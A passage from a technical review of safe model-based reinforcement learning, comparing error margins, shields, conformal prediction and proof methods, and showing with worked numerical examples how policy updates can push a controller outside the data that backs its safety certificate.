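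The bound enters SPICE through the *weakest precondition*, the least restrictive condition on the coming actions that guarantees safety on the model. In an example from the paper, a car has velocity 0.9 and a speed limit of 1. Its next velocity is v + 0.1a, with an error of up to 0.01 in either direction. SPICE works backwards from the speed limit, replaces each future velocity by its formula, and inserts the worst error each time. For two steps, this gives

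0.9 + 0.1a₀ + 0.01 ≤ 1

0.9 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ + 0.02 ≤ 1

If the policy proposes a₀ = 1, SPICE looks for the closest a₀ for which some a₁ satisfies both conditions. The paper gives 0.8, which is correct if the car cannot brake. If the car can brake, a₀ = 0.9 followed by a₁ = −0.1 also works and is closer to 1.

The allowance for error grows by 0.01 per step and reaches 0.05 after five. A car that cannot brake and already drives at 0.96 therefore has no provably safe sequence of five actions, even though it could stay safe by holding its speed if the errors were small. When SPICE finds no safe sequence, it falls back on a simple backup controller that cannot always prevent a violation. This helps explain why looking very far ahead led to more violations in several tasks, including car following. Looking only one step ahead was usually poor too, so SPICE uses five steps as a compromise.

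The margin also has to cover the error of SPICE's linear approximation. For example, if the model contains sin θ and SPICE approximates it by θ, the error is 0.0002 at θ = 0.1, 0.02 at θ = 0.5 and 0.16 at θ = 1. A margin that is large enough for the next step can be too small a few steps later.

### Gaussian-process bounds

A *Gaussian process* predicts both a mean μ(z) and a standard deviation σ(z) for every input z, here a state and an action. The standard deviation is small near recorded transitions and grows with distance from them. How quickly it grows depends on the *length scale*, the distance over which the function's values stay closely related. After one noise-free measurement, with a length scale of 1 and an initial standard deviation of 1, σ is 0.10 at a distance of 0.1, 0.47 at 0.5 and 0.80 at 1. The margin is therefore wide where data are missing, whereas VELM uses the same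 ε everywhere.

Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, restates a standard confidence band for the true function f. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(z) − μ(z)| ≤ βσ(z) for all z, where β = B + 4σ₀√(τ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

Here σ₀ describes the size of the measurement noise, and τ is the most information about f that the given number of measurements could provide. B is an upper limit on the *norm* of f, a number that is larger for functions that vary more strongly.

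The band covers all inputs at once, so the risk δ applies once to the model rather than again at every step. If the disturbances during operation also have a known limit, the guarantee, unlike VELM's, is as strong for 1,000 steps as for ten.

B is difficult to choose. With σ₀ = 0.05, τ = 20 and δ = 0.05, β is about 3 for B = 2 and about 11 for B = 10, so the second band is almost four times as wide. Recorded data can show that B is too small but can never show that it is large enough, because f could have a bump between the measurements that increases its norm. The length scale raises a similar problem. Doubling it from 1 to 2 reduces σ from 0.80 to 0.47 at a distance of 1 from a measurement, and engineers usually estimate the length scale from the same data. Goodall mentions replacing B with the *Lipschitz constant* of f, the fastest rate at which f can change, but someone has to know or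 estimate that constant too.

Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control*, report that such bounds are generally too conservative, so researchers choose the scaling factor heuristically in experiments. Wu and colleagues cite a 2017 method by Berkenkamp and others as one whose safety is proved under idealised assumptions that do not hold in practice. Goodall's analysis relies on that method.

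Lew and colleagues prefer a neural network that they train in advance on many related systems, such as one robot with different payloads. On a new system, only the last layer's weights change. The method computes a set that should contain the right weights and looks for a plan that is safe for all of them. Since the payload stays the same during a run, so do the right weights, and the guarantee again holds for all steps jointly. The guarantee depends on the noise being bounded and the network being able to represent the new system. Engineers can test how well the advance training worked before they deploy the robot, which is an advantage over relying on a norm that nobody can measure.

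### Recovery-based shielding

Goodall uses Gaussian processes to build a shield. The shield relies on a linear backup controller and a safe region that the system never leaves under this controller. Before each step, the shield uses the Gaussian processes to predict what would happen if the proposed action were followed by N steps of the backup controller. The prediction is a sequence of ellipsoids that should contain the state with high probability. If all the ellipsoids are safe and the last one lies inside the safe region, the shield allows the proposed action. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

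Each check may be wrong with probability ε_t, and the theorem adds these probabilities up. With ε_t = 10⁻⁴ and 200 steps, a run is safe with probability at least 1 − 0.02 = 0.98, which is the paper's lower bound for balancing a pole on a cart. (The caption of the results table gives ε_t as 10⁻⁵, but the printed bounds fit 10⁻⁴.)

Goodall tested the shield on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs each. The table shows the average reward for five of these tasks. MPS and DMPS are shields given the exact dynamics, and both kept every run safe.

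| Task | Goodall's shield | Better of MPS and DMPS | Constrained Policy Optimization | Safe share of its runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole at a target speed | 30.7 | 65.1 | 152.0 | 98.0% |
| Mountain car | 91.3 | 85.1 | −30.4 | 99.5% |
| Obstacle in the path | 22.9 | 20.2 | 15.3 | 93.9% |
| Several obstacles | 15.5 | 11.3 | 8.6 | 92.4% |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 | 97.6% |

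Goodall's shield had some violations early in training, before the Gaussian processes had enough data, but none on any of the ten tasks by the end. On the hopping robot, the shield intervened at every step, so the backup controller kept the robot upright and the learned policy never acted. Goodall derived that controller from the simulator's own dynamics, so the dynamics were not entirely unknown. A real robot would need another source for the controller and its safe region.

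The theorem assumes that the Gaussian processes are well calibrated, but the ellipsoids don't use the factor β. Their size depends only on ε_t and the standard deviations the processes predict. The formula also makes the radius too small, especially for systems with several variables. For ε_t = 10⁻⁴, it gives a radius of 3.72 standard deviations. With one variable, that radius leaves out 0.02 percent of a normal distribution instead of 0.01 percent, and the correct radius is 3.89. With four variables, the ellipsoid leaves out 0.8 percent, and the correct radius is 4.85. The chance of crossing any one straight edge of the safe region at any one step is still at most 10⁻⁴, but each check covers several edges and many steps.

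Another assumption is that the predicted states are close to normally distributed. Goodall tested this with 5,000 simulated states per step and considers the deviations mostly negligible. In one obstacle task, however, the states at 13 of 21 steps failed the normality tests, including those at the last nine. The measured deviations were small, but a state from the most extreme 1 in 10,000 would appear on average only once in every two sets of 5,000. The tests therefore provide almost no evidence about the extreme states on which the guarantee depends.

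In return, the ellipsoids require much less computation than simulation. Checking an action by simulation to the same level, with 99 percent confidence, would take about 46,000 runs. With a lookahead of 100 steps, the ellipsoids took 6.5 seconds, while only 5,000 simulated runs took 116 seconds. Even a lookahead of five steps took 0.7 seconds, which is too slow for a cart that needs a new action every 0.02 seconds.

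### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns held-out residuals into a margin without any assumption about smoothness or about the shape of the errors. Engineers sort the n residuals from smallest to largest and use the one at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 residuals and δ = 0.1, the margin is the 90th smallest.

The method assumes *exchangeability*, which means that the n residuals and the next one are equally likely to occur in any order. This holds if they are all drawn independently from the same distribution. Under exchangeability, the next residual is equally likely to take each of the n + 1 possible ranks, so it is at most the k-th smallest of the n residuals with probability at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − δ.

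For δ = 5 × 10⁻⁵, 19,999 residuals are enough, and the margin is the largest of them. This is a third of the earlier count of 60,000 because the conformal guarantee also averages over the held-out sets that engineers might have drawn. For one set of 19,999, there is a 37 percent chance that the true exceedance rate is above 5 × 10⁻⁵. With 60,000, this chance falls to 5 percent.

Conformal prediction also works on whole runs, which avoids the problem that neighbouring transitions resemble each other. Engineers record one number per run, its largest residual. In the scalar example, the model's error is 0.15s. Under the policy a = −0.578s the state shrinks, so the error is largest at the first step. If the starting states are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.1, the largest residual in a run lies between 0.135 and 0.165. For δ = 0.01, engineers need 99 runs and use the largest of the 99 values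 as the margin, which is 0.1647 on average. The residuals of a new run then stay within this margin at every step with probability at least 99 percent, however long the run is.

This is close to the true maximum of 0.165, and finding it did not require knowing the error's formula. But the 99 percent is an average over starting states, so every run that starts very near 1.1 may exceed the margin, and the method does not limit by how much. The guarantee also applies only to the policy that produced the 99 runs, because runs from an updated policy are not exchangeable with them.

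### Bounded noise and a known formula

If engineers know a firm limit on the noise, every recorded transition rules out some models completely. Suppose the scalar machine follows s′ = cs + a + w, with an unknown c and noise w between −0.01 and 0.01. With a = 0, the machine moves from 1 to 1.355, so c lies between 1.345 and 1.365. It also moves from 0.5 to 0.667, so c lies between 1.314 and 1.354. Only values between 1.345 and 1.354 fit both transitions. This range applies at every state, including unmeasured ones, with no probability that it is wrong.

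The guarantee depends on the formula and the noise limit. If the engineers had assumed a limit of 0.005, the two transitions would require c to be at least 1.350 and at most 1.344. No value of c meets both requirements, so the engineers would know that the formula or the limit was wrong.

Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) apply this idea to neural controllers in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*. They assume that engineers can list all functions that may appear in the equations of motion, such as the sine of an angle, and that only the coefficients are unknown. The method trains a controller together with a *Lyapunov function* V, an energy-like quantity that must decrease along every motion. The training loss and the final proof both include extra terms for the largest coefficient errors the noise could have caused, so V has to decrease for every model consistent with the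 data.

For an inverted pendulum, 50 measurements with errors of up to 0.01 were enough to certify a controller with 50 neurons. The certificate shows that the pendulum returns to its upright position, which is a stability property, but it can also imply safety. V never increases, so if the set of states where V is at most some value c lies inside the verified region, a run that starts in that set stays in it. The run is then safe if the set contains no forbidden state.

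The analysis assumes noise only in the recorded data, so the proof doesn't cover disturbances during operation, such as a gust of wind. Near the upright position, the proof also needs an upper bound on the curvature of the dynamics. Hu and colleagues use the largest value among densely sampled points as this bound, so this part is not a strict proof, although the resulting threshold is about four times as large as necessary.

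They report that more data make their conditions harder to satisfy, though they could still certify the pendulum controller with 1,000 samples. This happens because they use a single bound on the total noise across the data set, and this bound grows with the number of samples. By contrast, intersecting the ranges from separate transitions, as in the scalar example, can only narrow the set of possible models.

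### Reachable sets directly from data

When nobody knows the formula, a Lipschitz constant can take its place. Selim, Alanwar and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis*, compute a robot's reachable sets from recorded transitions and a known limit on the noise. At each step of a plan, their method fits a linear model around the planned state and action and uses it to move the current set forward. It then widens the result by the noise, by the range of the linear model's residuals on the data, and by

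L · r / 2

L is the Lipschitz constant and r is the largest gap between neighbouring data points. With L = 1.35 and r = 0.02, this adds 0.0135 in each direction. VELM's margin has no term for the gaps between data points.

Every plan must end with the robot stopped. If a reachable set touches an obstacle, the method adjusts the actions by gradient descent. If it finds no safe plan in time, the robot continues with the previous one. The safety theorem then covers all future steps with no failure probability.

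Selim and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots, with 500 time steps of recorded data for each, and observed no collisions. On the hardest task, a six-rotor aircraft in steady wind, the collision rate was 63 percent without a safety layer and 2, 7 and 14 percent with three other safety methods. A decision took 72 milliseconds on average, and the control step was 100 milliseconds.

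These are strong test results, but 500 data points are hardly enough to show that the theorem's conditions hold. One of the robots has four state variables and two action variables, so a regular grid of 500 points would have fewer than three values per variable. Selim and colleagues also estimate L from the data, using the steepest slope between recorded points, but there may be a steeper slope elsewhere. They acknowledge that the number of samples needed to estimate L grows rapidly with the number of variables, and they leave determining the minimum amount of data to future work.

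### Comparing the margins

A designer who knows the form of the equations should use that knowledge, because it is the easiest way to extend an error margin beyond the data. Held-out runs can then show whether the assumptions fail in ordinary operation. Without such knowledge, the designer must choose between a narrow margin that holds on average and a wide one that depends on a smoothness constant.

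| Method | Main assumption | Guarantee | Cost in conservatism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training residual (Wang and Zhu) | The error limit holds beyond the training data | (1 − δ)^t over t steps, with δ assumed | Low, but the margin may be too narrow |
| Held-out residuals | Independent transitions from one source | Average exceedance rate, with a stated confidence | Low, but small rates need tens of thousands of transitions |
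| PAC-style bound (Anderson and colleagues) | The error limit holds at every state and action | (1 − δ)^t over t steps | Grows with each step of lookahead |
| Gaussian-process band | Known limits on the norm and the noise | All states at once, with probability 1 − δ | High if B is a safe upper limit |
| Recovery-based shield (Goodall) | Calibrated model, nearly normal states, known backup controller | Run is safe with probability 1 − ε, where ε is the sum of the ε_t | High if the backup controller's safe region is small |
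| Conformal prediction | Exchangeable transitions or runs | Average over new cases and held-out sets | Low |
| Known formula, bounded noise (Hu and colleagues) | Complete list of functions and a true noise limit | Stability for every model that fits the data | Moderate, and higher with a single limit on total noise |
| Lipschitz constant, bounded noise (Selim and colleagues) | True values for L, the gap r and the noise limit | Every transition, with no failure probability | High unless the data are dense |

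## When policy updates lead outside the data

Most of the margins in the last section are based on transitions recorded under an earlier policy. Training then selects an update because the new policy looks safe on the model fitted to those transitions. But the new policy takes different actions and reaches different states, where the margin may not hold. This change in the data distribution is called *distribution shift*. Here training itself causes the shift, so recording more runs of the old policy does not help.

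### An actuator with a hidden limit

Suppose the scalar machine still follows s′ = 1.35s + a, but its actuator delivers at most 0.6 in either direction, so a command of −0.7 has the same effect as −0.6. The engineers do not know about this limit. Their model is still s′ = 1.2s + a with a margin of 0.165. Every run starts with s between 0.9 and 1.1, and the rule requires s′ ≤ 0.8 after one step.

They record data on a test stand, where breaking the rule does no harm, using the policy a = −0.5s. The commands never exceed 0.55, so the actuator never saturates and the margin covers every recorded transition. It would also cover any number of held-out transitions from this policy. A conformal margin computed from the same runs would be no wider.

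At θ = 0.5 the simple verifier computes a safety loss of 0.235, and training raises θ until the loss reaches zero at θ ≈ 0.761. At s = 1.1 the new policy commands −0.837, but the actuator delivers only −0.6, so the next state is 1.485 − 0.6 = 0.885, which breaks the rule. The model predicts 0.483, an error of about 0.40, which is more than twice the margin. The certificate is still valid for the model with its margin.

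| θ | Strongest command | Upper end of the box, with margin | Largest real s′ | Largest model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.550 | 1.035 | 0.935 | 0.165 |
| 0.600 | 0.660 | 0.945 | 0.885 | 0.225 |
| 0.700 | 0.770 | 0.855 | 0.885 | 0.335 |
| 0.761 | 0.837 | 0.800 | 0.885 | 0.402 |

The update made the machine safer, cutting the share of runs that break the rule from 79 to 31 percent if the starting states are spread evenly. But the engineers now have a proof that seems to rule out any violation. No value of θ could have prevented every violation, because even full braking from s = 1.1 leads to 0.885. The correct answer would have been to exclude starting states above 1.037.

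VELM refits its model when a transition falls outside the margin, but its formulas contain no minimum or maximum, so they cannot express saturation exactly. Suppose the refit only widens the margin to 0.402. The simple verifier then requires θ ≥ 1.024, which produces an error of 0.69, and the next refit requires a still larger θ. This loop never ends, and in each round the machine's next run can contradict the certificate.

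### Model exploitation

Saturation affects every strong command in the same way, but a learned model also has many irregular errors, some of which make a policy look better than it is and some worse. An optimiser compares many policies and keeps the one that looks best, so it tends to select a policy that the errors make look better than it is. Suppose 100 policies are equally safe, and the model's estimate of each policy's clearance has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the model then overestimates the clearance of the best-looking policy by about 0.25. With 10,000 policies, the average overestimate is about 0.39.

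Researchers call this *model exploitation*, and *RENEW* (2026) describes it as the central vulnerability of reinforcement learning with learned models. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points to a mismatch of objectives. Engineers fit the model to minimise prediction error, while the agent maximises reward. An error that hardly affects the average prediction can therefore strongly affect the choice of policy.

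*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a model as exploitable if one policy earns more than another on the model but less in reality. The paper proves that any sufficiently rich set of policies contains such a pair, unless the model or reality rates all policies equally, or both rank them identically. In outline, the proof considers small changes to a policy. If some change increases the reward on the model and reduces it in reality, the policies before and after the change are such a pair. If no such change exists anywhere, the two rankings must agree.

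The theorem shows that a misranked pair exists, but training may never encounter it, and the difference in reward may be tiny. The paper therefore also calculates a *safe horizon*, the longest planning horizon for which no misranking can exceed a tolerance ε in both systems:

H = ½ · [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and δ is the largest difference between the modelled and true probabilities of any set of next states. For ε = 1, the safe horizon H is 11 steps when δ = 0.01 and only about 33 when δ = 0.001. The formula is of little use for deterministic machines, because any wrong prediction, however close, makes δ equal to 1 and reduces H to 1 + ε. The theory also covers only finitely many states and actions, and it ranks policies by expected reward, not by their worst violation.

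Experiments suggest that exploitation is common but manageable. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents typically exploit the errors of learned models, and that avoiding uncertain predictions substantially improves both learning speed and final performance. Using this approach, the Mini Wheelbot, an unstable one-wheeled robot, learned to race after 11 minutes of real driving and clearly outperformed a conventional planning controller. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little sign of exploitation on a simulated two-link pendulum. Predicted and actual rewards differed only slightly over 30 test episodes, probably because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step, protection that a proof over hundreds of steps does not have.

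### How a safety loss changes the risk

A safety loss reduces exploitation of model errors because it stops driving changes to the policy once it reaches zero. In the scalar example, training can stop at θ = 0.761, whereas a reward for small values of s′ would raise θ to 1.2, where the model predicts s′ = 0. The verifier also checks every state in a box, so a model error that makes the policy look safer at a single state usually does not lower the loss, because the worst case elsewhere is unchanged.

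A systematic error such as saturation affects all the relevant states at once. A safety loss then favors exactly the commands whose safety the model overestimates, and a sound verifier confirms the result because it relies on the same model. Data about failures are also scarce because careful engineers avoid recording failures.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show what can happen when a robot learns safety inside such a model. A simulated car has to avoid two forbidden regions, but the training images never show it inside the second one. When an imagined run enters that region, the model predicts that the car jumps to a safe place, so a safety filter trained on these predictions treats the region as harmless. Optimising safety directly does not protect the filter from this error. Compared with a reward,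 a safety loss probably makes policies less likely to exploit the model's errors, but makes the exploitation harder to notice because the policy comes with a proof.

### Smaller policy steps

Engineers can limit the size of each update and test the machine before the next one. With steps of 0.045, training moves θ from 0.5 to 0.545 and then to 0.59. At 0.545, the strongest command is just below 0.6. At 0.59, the error exceeds the margin in about a third of runs, so ten runs would have a 98 percent chance of revealing the problem, long before θ reaches 0.761. But engineers would have to run each intermediate policy without a valid proof for the machine.

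*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) aims for a guarantee before each new policy runs. In its main example, a car drives near a pedestrian whose behaviour depends on how the car drives, so data about a slow car do not apply to a fast one. The problem is similar to the Lucas critique in economics, the argument that people may respond to a new policy in ways that invalidate the model behind it.

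The method runs the current plan n times and uses conformal prediction to find a radius q around the pedestrian's predicted path. Before changing the plan, it enlarges the radius to

q + β · (largest change in any action)

The constant β bounds how far the pedestrian's path can move for each unit of change in the car's actions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive it from Lipschitz constants, which they assume to be known. They also assume that the first plan is safe. Results from simulations with a car and a quadcopter were consistent with the guarantee. The method needs at least 150 runs of each plan to guarantee 90 percent safety with 95 percent confidence, and nearly 15,000 to guarantee 99 percent safety with the same confidence.

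The scalar machine shows why the first policy has to be safe. Suppose the engineers know that the model's error can grow by at most 1 for each unit of additional command. Starting from the data at θ = 0.5, an exact verifier bounds the next state from s = 1.1 by

1.32 − 1.1θ + 0.165 + 1.1(θ − 0.5) = 0.935

This bound is the same for every θ above 0.5. Each increase in braking could be useless, so no untested update provably helps. If the first policy had some clearance, the same calculation could certify small changes that use up part of it. The method can therefore extend a proof of safety from one policy to the next, but on this machine it cannot prove an update safe if the old policy was unsafe.

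### Staying near the data

A designer can also add the limits of the data to the safety rule. In the scalar example, the extra condition is |a| ≤ 0.55. The two conditions then conflict, and training stops at θ ≈ 0.62 with a loss of 0.13. The policy's safety remains undecided, which is much better than a false proof.

Applied strictly, this approach would forbid every update. The old policy took only one action in each state, so its data contain no other state-action pairs. The data even fit the formula s′ = 0.85s, which describes a machine whose actuator has no effect. Exploration noise helps. If the engineers had added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 to the old policy, about 4 percent of the first commands would have exceeded 0.6 and reached the limit.

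With many variables, it is hard to tell where the data end. Frauenknecht and colleagues use an *ensemble*, several neural networks trained on different resamples of the data. The networks' predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to differ elsewhere. The method ends a simulated run when the predictions differ by more than a threshold or too much uncertainty has accumulated.

They justify this with a bound on exploitation. The real reward is at least the predicted reward minus a correction that grows with the horizon and with the largest model error in the region where the policy uses the model. Leaving out the uncertain region therefore permits longer horizons. But disagreement between models is only a substitute for the error, which nobody can measure without data. An ensemble of formulas s′ = cs + a would agree perfectly about a command of −0.837, because none of them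 can represent saturation. Frauenknecht and colleagues assume that their models have enough capacity to avoid this.

Gallieri, Mirrazavi Salehian and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Interactive Model-Based Learning*, train a network to output large uncertainty outside its data. When new data arrive, the training loss penalizes any increase in uncertainty at the recorded points, so the verified region can grow from round to round. They acknowledge that most neural networks have difficulty meeting the basic requirement that predictions contain the real transitions. They tested the parts of the method on a simulated pendulum and left the complete loop to future work.

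Seo and colleagues treat uncertain transitions as failures. Their filter adds the ensemble's disagreement to the state and learns to avoid both known failures and uncertain predictions. They report that the filter prevented failures in simulation and on a robot arm playing Jenga, despite the limited training data.

Conformal prediction sets the filter's uncertainty threshold and guarantees that most familiar transitions fall below it, which limits false alarms. The guarantee does not cover unfamiliar transitions, which are the dangerous ones, so it does not bound the share of them that also fall below the threshold. Bounding that share would require examples of the unknown hazards.

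Dyna-SAuR, a related filter in the overview by Frauenknecht and colleagues, reduced failures by two orders of magnitude compared with methods that limit an average cost. It becomes less restrictive as the data cover more of the state space. It has no rigorous guarantee because it evaluates actions using sampled runs of the model.

### Several candidate models

In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) start with a finite set of models rather than a single one, each with its own verified controller. At every step the agent may take only actions that are safe under all the remaining models. It then compares the observed transition with each model and discards those that the transition contradicts, so more actions become available as the set shrinks.

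The safety theorem has two main conditions. The correct model must be in the initial set, and in every state at least one action must be safe under all the remaining models. Under these conditions, the agent never discards the correct model, because no observation contradicts it. Every action the agent takes is safe under all the remaining models, including the correct one, and is therefore safe in reality.

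For the scalar machine, the two candidate models could be s′ = 1.35s + a and the same formula with the size of a limited to 0.6. The recordings from θ = 0.5 fit both. At s = 0.95, a command of −0.65 leads to 0.633 without the limit and 0.683 with it. Both values satisfy the rule, so the agent can safely find out which model is right. Fulton and Platzer also propose an active version of the algorithm that looks for such experiments. From s = 1.1, no action is safe under the second model, so the theorem does not apply, and this starting state is in fact too dangerous.

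They tested the method on cruise control in which an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration. Over 1,000 training episodes, it had no safety violations, while their earlier method, which relies on a single model, crashed 204 times. The new method also earned more reward. The candidates included the correct factor, so the experiment did not test what happens when every candidate is wrong.

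In that case the printed algorithm can permit dangerous actions. Once the data have refuted every model, the set is empty, so every action counts as safe under all its members. An implementation should instead switch to an emergency action once no models remain, although no proof covers that action. Measurement noise is also a problem because a noisy reading can appear to contradict the correct model.

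### Proofs with adjustable bounds

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list of models with a formula whose unknown quantities have adjustable bounds. An expert proves the shield safe once, for all permitted values of these bounds. At runtime the machine uses measurements to tighten the bounds, which makes the shield less restrictive without a new proof.

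One of their examples is a train that must stop before a certain point. Its actual acceleration is ku + c, where u is the commanded acceleration and k and c are unknown. If B is the strongest braking command, the train can rely on a braking rate of only

k_low · B − c_high

where k_low is the lower bound on k and c_high the upper bound on c. Suppose that B is 1 m/s² and the train travels at 20 m/s. With k_low = 0.6 and c_high = 0.1, the guaranteed rate is 0.5 m/s², so the train must start braking 400 m before the stopping point. If measurements later give 0.85 and 0.05, the distance falls to 250 m.

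Measurements contain noise, so each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. Feng and colleagues set a total *safety budget*, such as one in a million, and each new bound uses part of it. When the budget runs out, the bounds stop changing, but the shield stays active. The theorem guarantees that an entire run, however long, is safe with probability at least one minus the budget.

This guarantee depends on rules for using the measurements. Averaging 100 readings reduces the allowance for Gaussian noise to a tenth, but a program that averaged only the most favourable readings would obtain a false bound. The part of the system that chooses which readings to combine therefore cannot see their values. It also cannot reuse a reading in a later control cycle, because by then the machine's state may reveal something about the reading's value.

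The table gives the average reward in each test and the average number of crashes during training without a shield:

| Task | No shield | Fixed shield | Adaptive shield | Training crashes without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Trains on irregular tracks, little noise | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Trains on regular tracks, more noise | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
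| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

No crashes occurred in training or testing with either shield. The adaptive shield recovered most of the reward that the fixed one lost, and it added at most about 15 percent to the training time. The expert's work is also manageable, since software could prove 27 of the 32 required statements with little or no guidance, and an experienced user could prove each of the other five in under an hour.

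The simulated environments satisfied the assumptions of the proofs, so the theorem predicts the absence of crashes. That result provides no evidence about a machine whose equations have a different form. If the expert assumes that the scalar machine follows s′ = cs + ka but its actuator saturates, measurements with weak commands would tighten the bounds on c and k and allow the shield to rely on strong commands that the actuator cannot deliver. An expert who suspects a limit can include it as another unknown, and the shield then relies only on braking that measurements have confirmed. The expert has to add the limit because the method learns only the values of quantities already in the model.

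### When the first contradiction is the accident

A monitor that compares each transition with the model can react only after the transition has happened. On the scalar machine with θ = 0.761, the first observation outside the margin may be the state 0.885 itself, in which case the monitor reports the model error and the violation at the same time.

Rules that concern several steps leave more time, but it may still be too little. The earlier car, at a gap of 11 m and a closing speed of 40 m/s, needs 8 m to brake according to the model. If the real brakes deliver only 70 m/s² instead of 100, it needs 11.4 m, so a crash is already certain. After a tenth of a second of braking, the monitor measures a closing speed of 33 m/s instead of 30 and detects the error. The gap is now 7.35 m but stopping requires 7.8 m, so the car still crashes.

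If the car had tested its brakes at a gap of 30 m, the same measurement would have come in time. Detection protects a machine only if some action is still safe under the real dynamics after the first surprising transition. The machine must therefore keep enough clearance for both the surprise and the recovery, which again requires an assumption about how large the surprise can be. Seo and colleagues make a related point about robots that can recognise unfamiliar situations but have no suitable response.

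### Cameras and generated images

Cameras make this harder because the model must also predict images. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, assume that the vehicle's dynamics are known but the relation between its position and the camera image is not. They train an *image generator*, a network that turns a state s and ten further numbers z into an image. The numbers z are meant to represent variations such as lighting and road texture.

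The verifier connects the generator, the controller and the dynamics in a closed loop. It starts from a single state and computes all the states that the vehicle could reach for any permitted z. The proof extends to the real camera under the assumption that, for every state and every real environment, some generated image lies within a distance ε of the real one. If this holds and the verifier allows for a difference of ε, its analysis covers every real image, so the real run stays inside the computed set.

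The guarantee is *semi-probabilistic* because it treats starting states and images differently. For images it covers the worst case. For starting states it relies on a random sample. If the verifier proves the rule for a share v of N sampled states, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, a new starting state is safe with a probability of at least

v − √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))

Ma and colleagues used 2,000 starting states. At 95 percent confidence, the formula subtracts 3 percentage points, so the guarantee is at most 97 percent even if every proof succeeds. In that case, the calculation for held-out tests without failures gives 99.85 percent from the same sample.

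Training starts with a controller that already drives well. The loss combines the deviation from this controller's actions with a safety term based on the verifier's upper and lower bounds on the distance from the lane centre. Reducing the safety term keeps the reachable positions close to the centre. Training also returns more often to starting states that are hard to verify and gradually lengthens the horizon.

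Ma and colleagues tested the method on simulated aircraft taxiing, simulated lane following and a one-tenth-scale car in a miniature city. The method guaranteed a significantly higher probability of staying in the lane than three other methods did, including the earlier one by Wu and colleagues, and it performed about as well as the reinforcement learning controllers in ordinary driving. But the images had only 8 by 16 grey pixels, far fewer than a normal camera provides.

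The generator can also fail when an update changes how the vehicle drives. Its 20,000 training images for simulated lane following covered positions up to 0.8 m from the lane centre and heading errors up to 0.15 radians. Since the dynamics are known, a designer could add these ranges to the safety rule and have the verifier check that the vehicle never leaves them. This would limit the distribution shift in position and heading, but not in lighting, weather or camera condition.

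For those variations, the guarantee depends entirely on the assumption about ε. Ma and colleagues say that in practice this assumption requires enough training data and a sufficiently expressive generator, but they report no measured value of ε. For the miniature city, they adapted the generator with 400 hand-labelled images. If none of these images contains glare from a low sun, the generator may be unable to produce it, in which case a proof over every possible z would not cover it.
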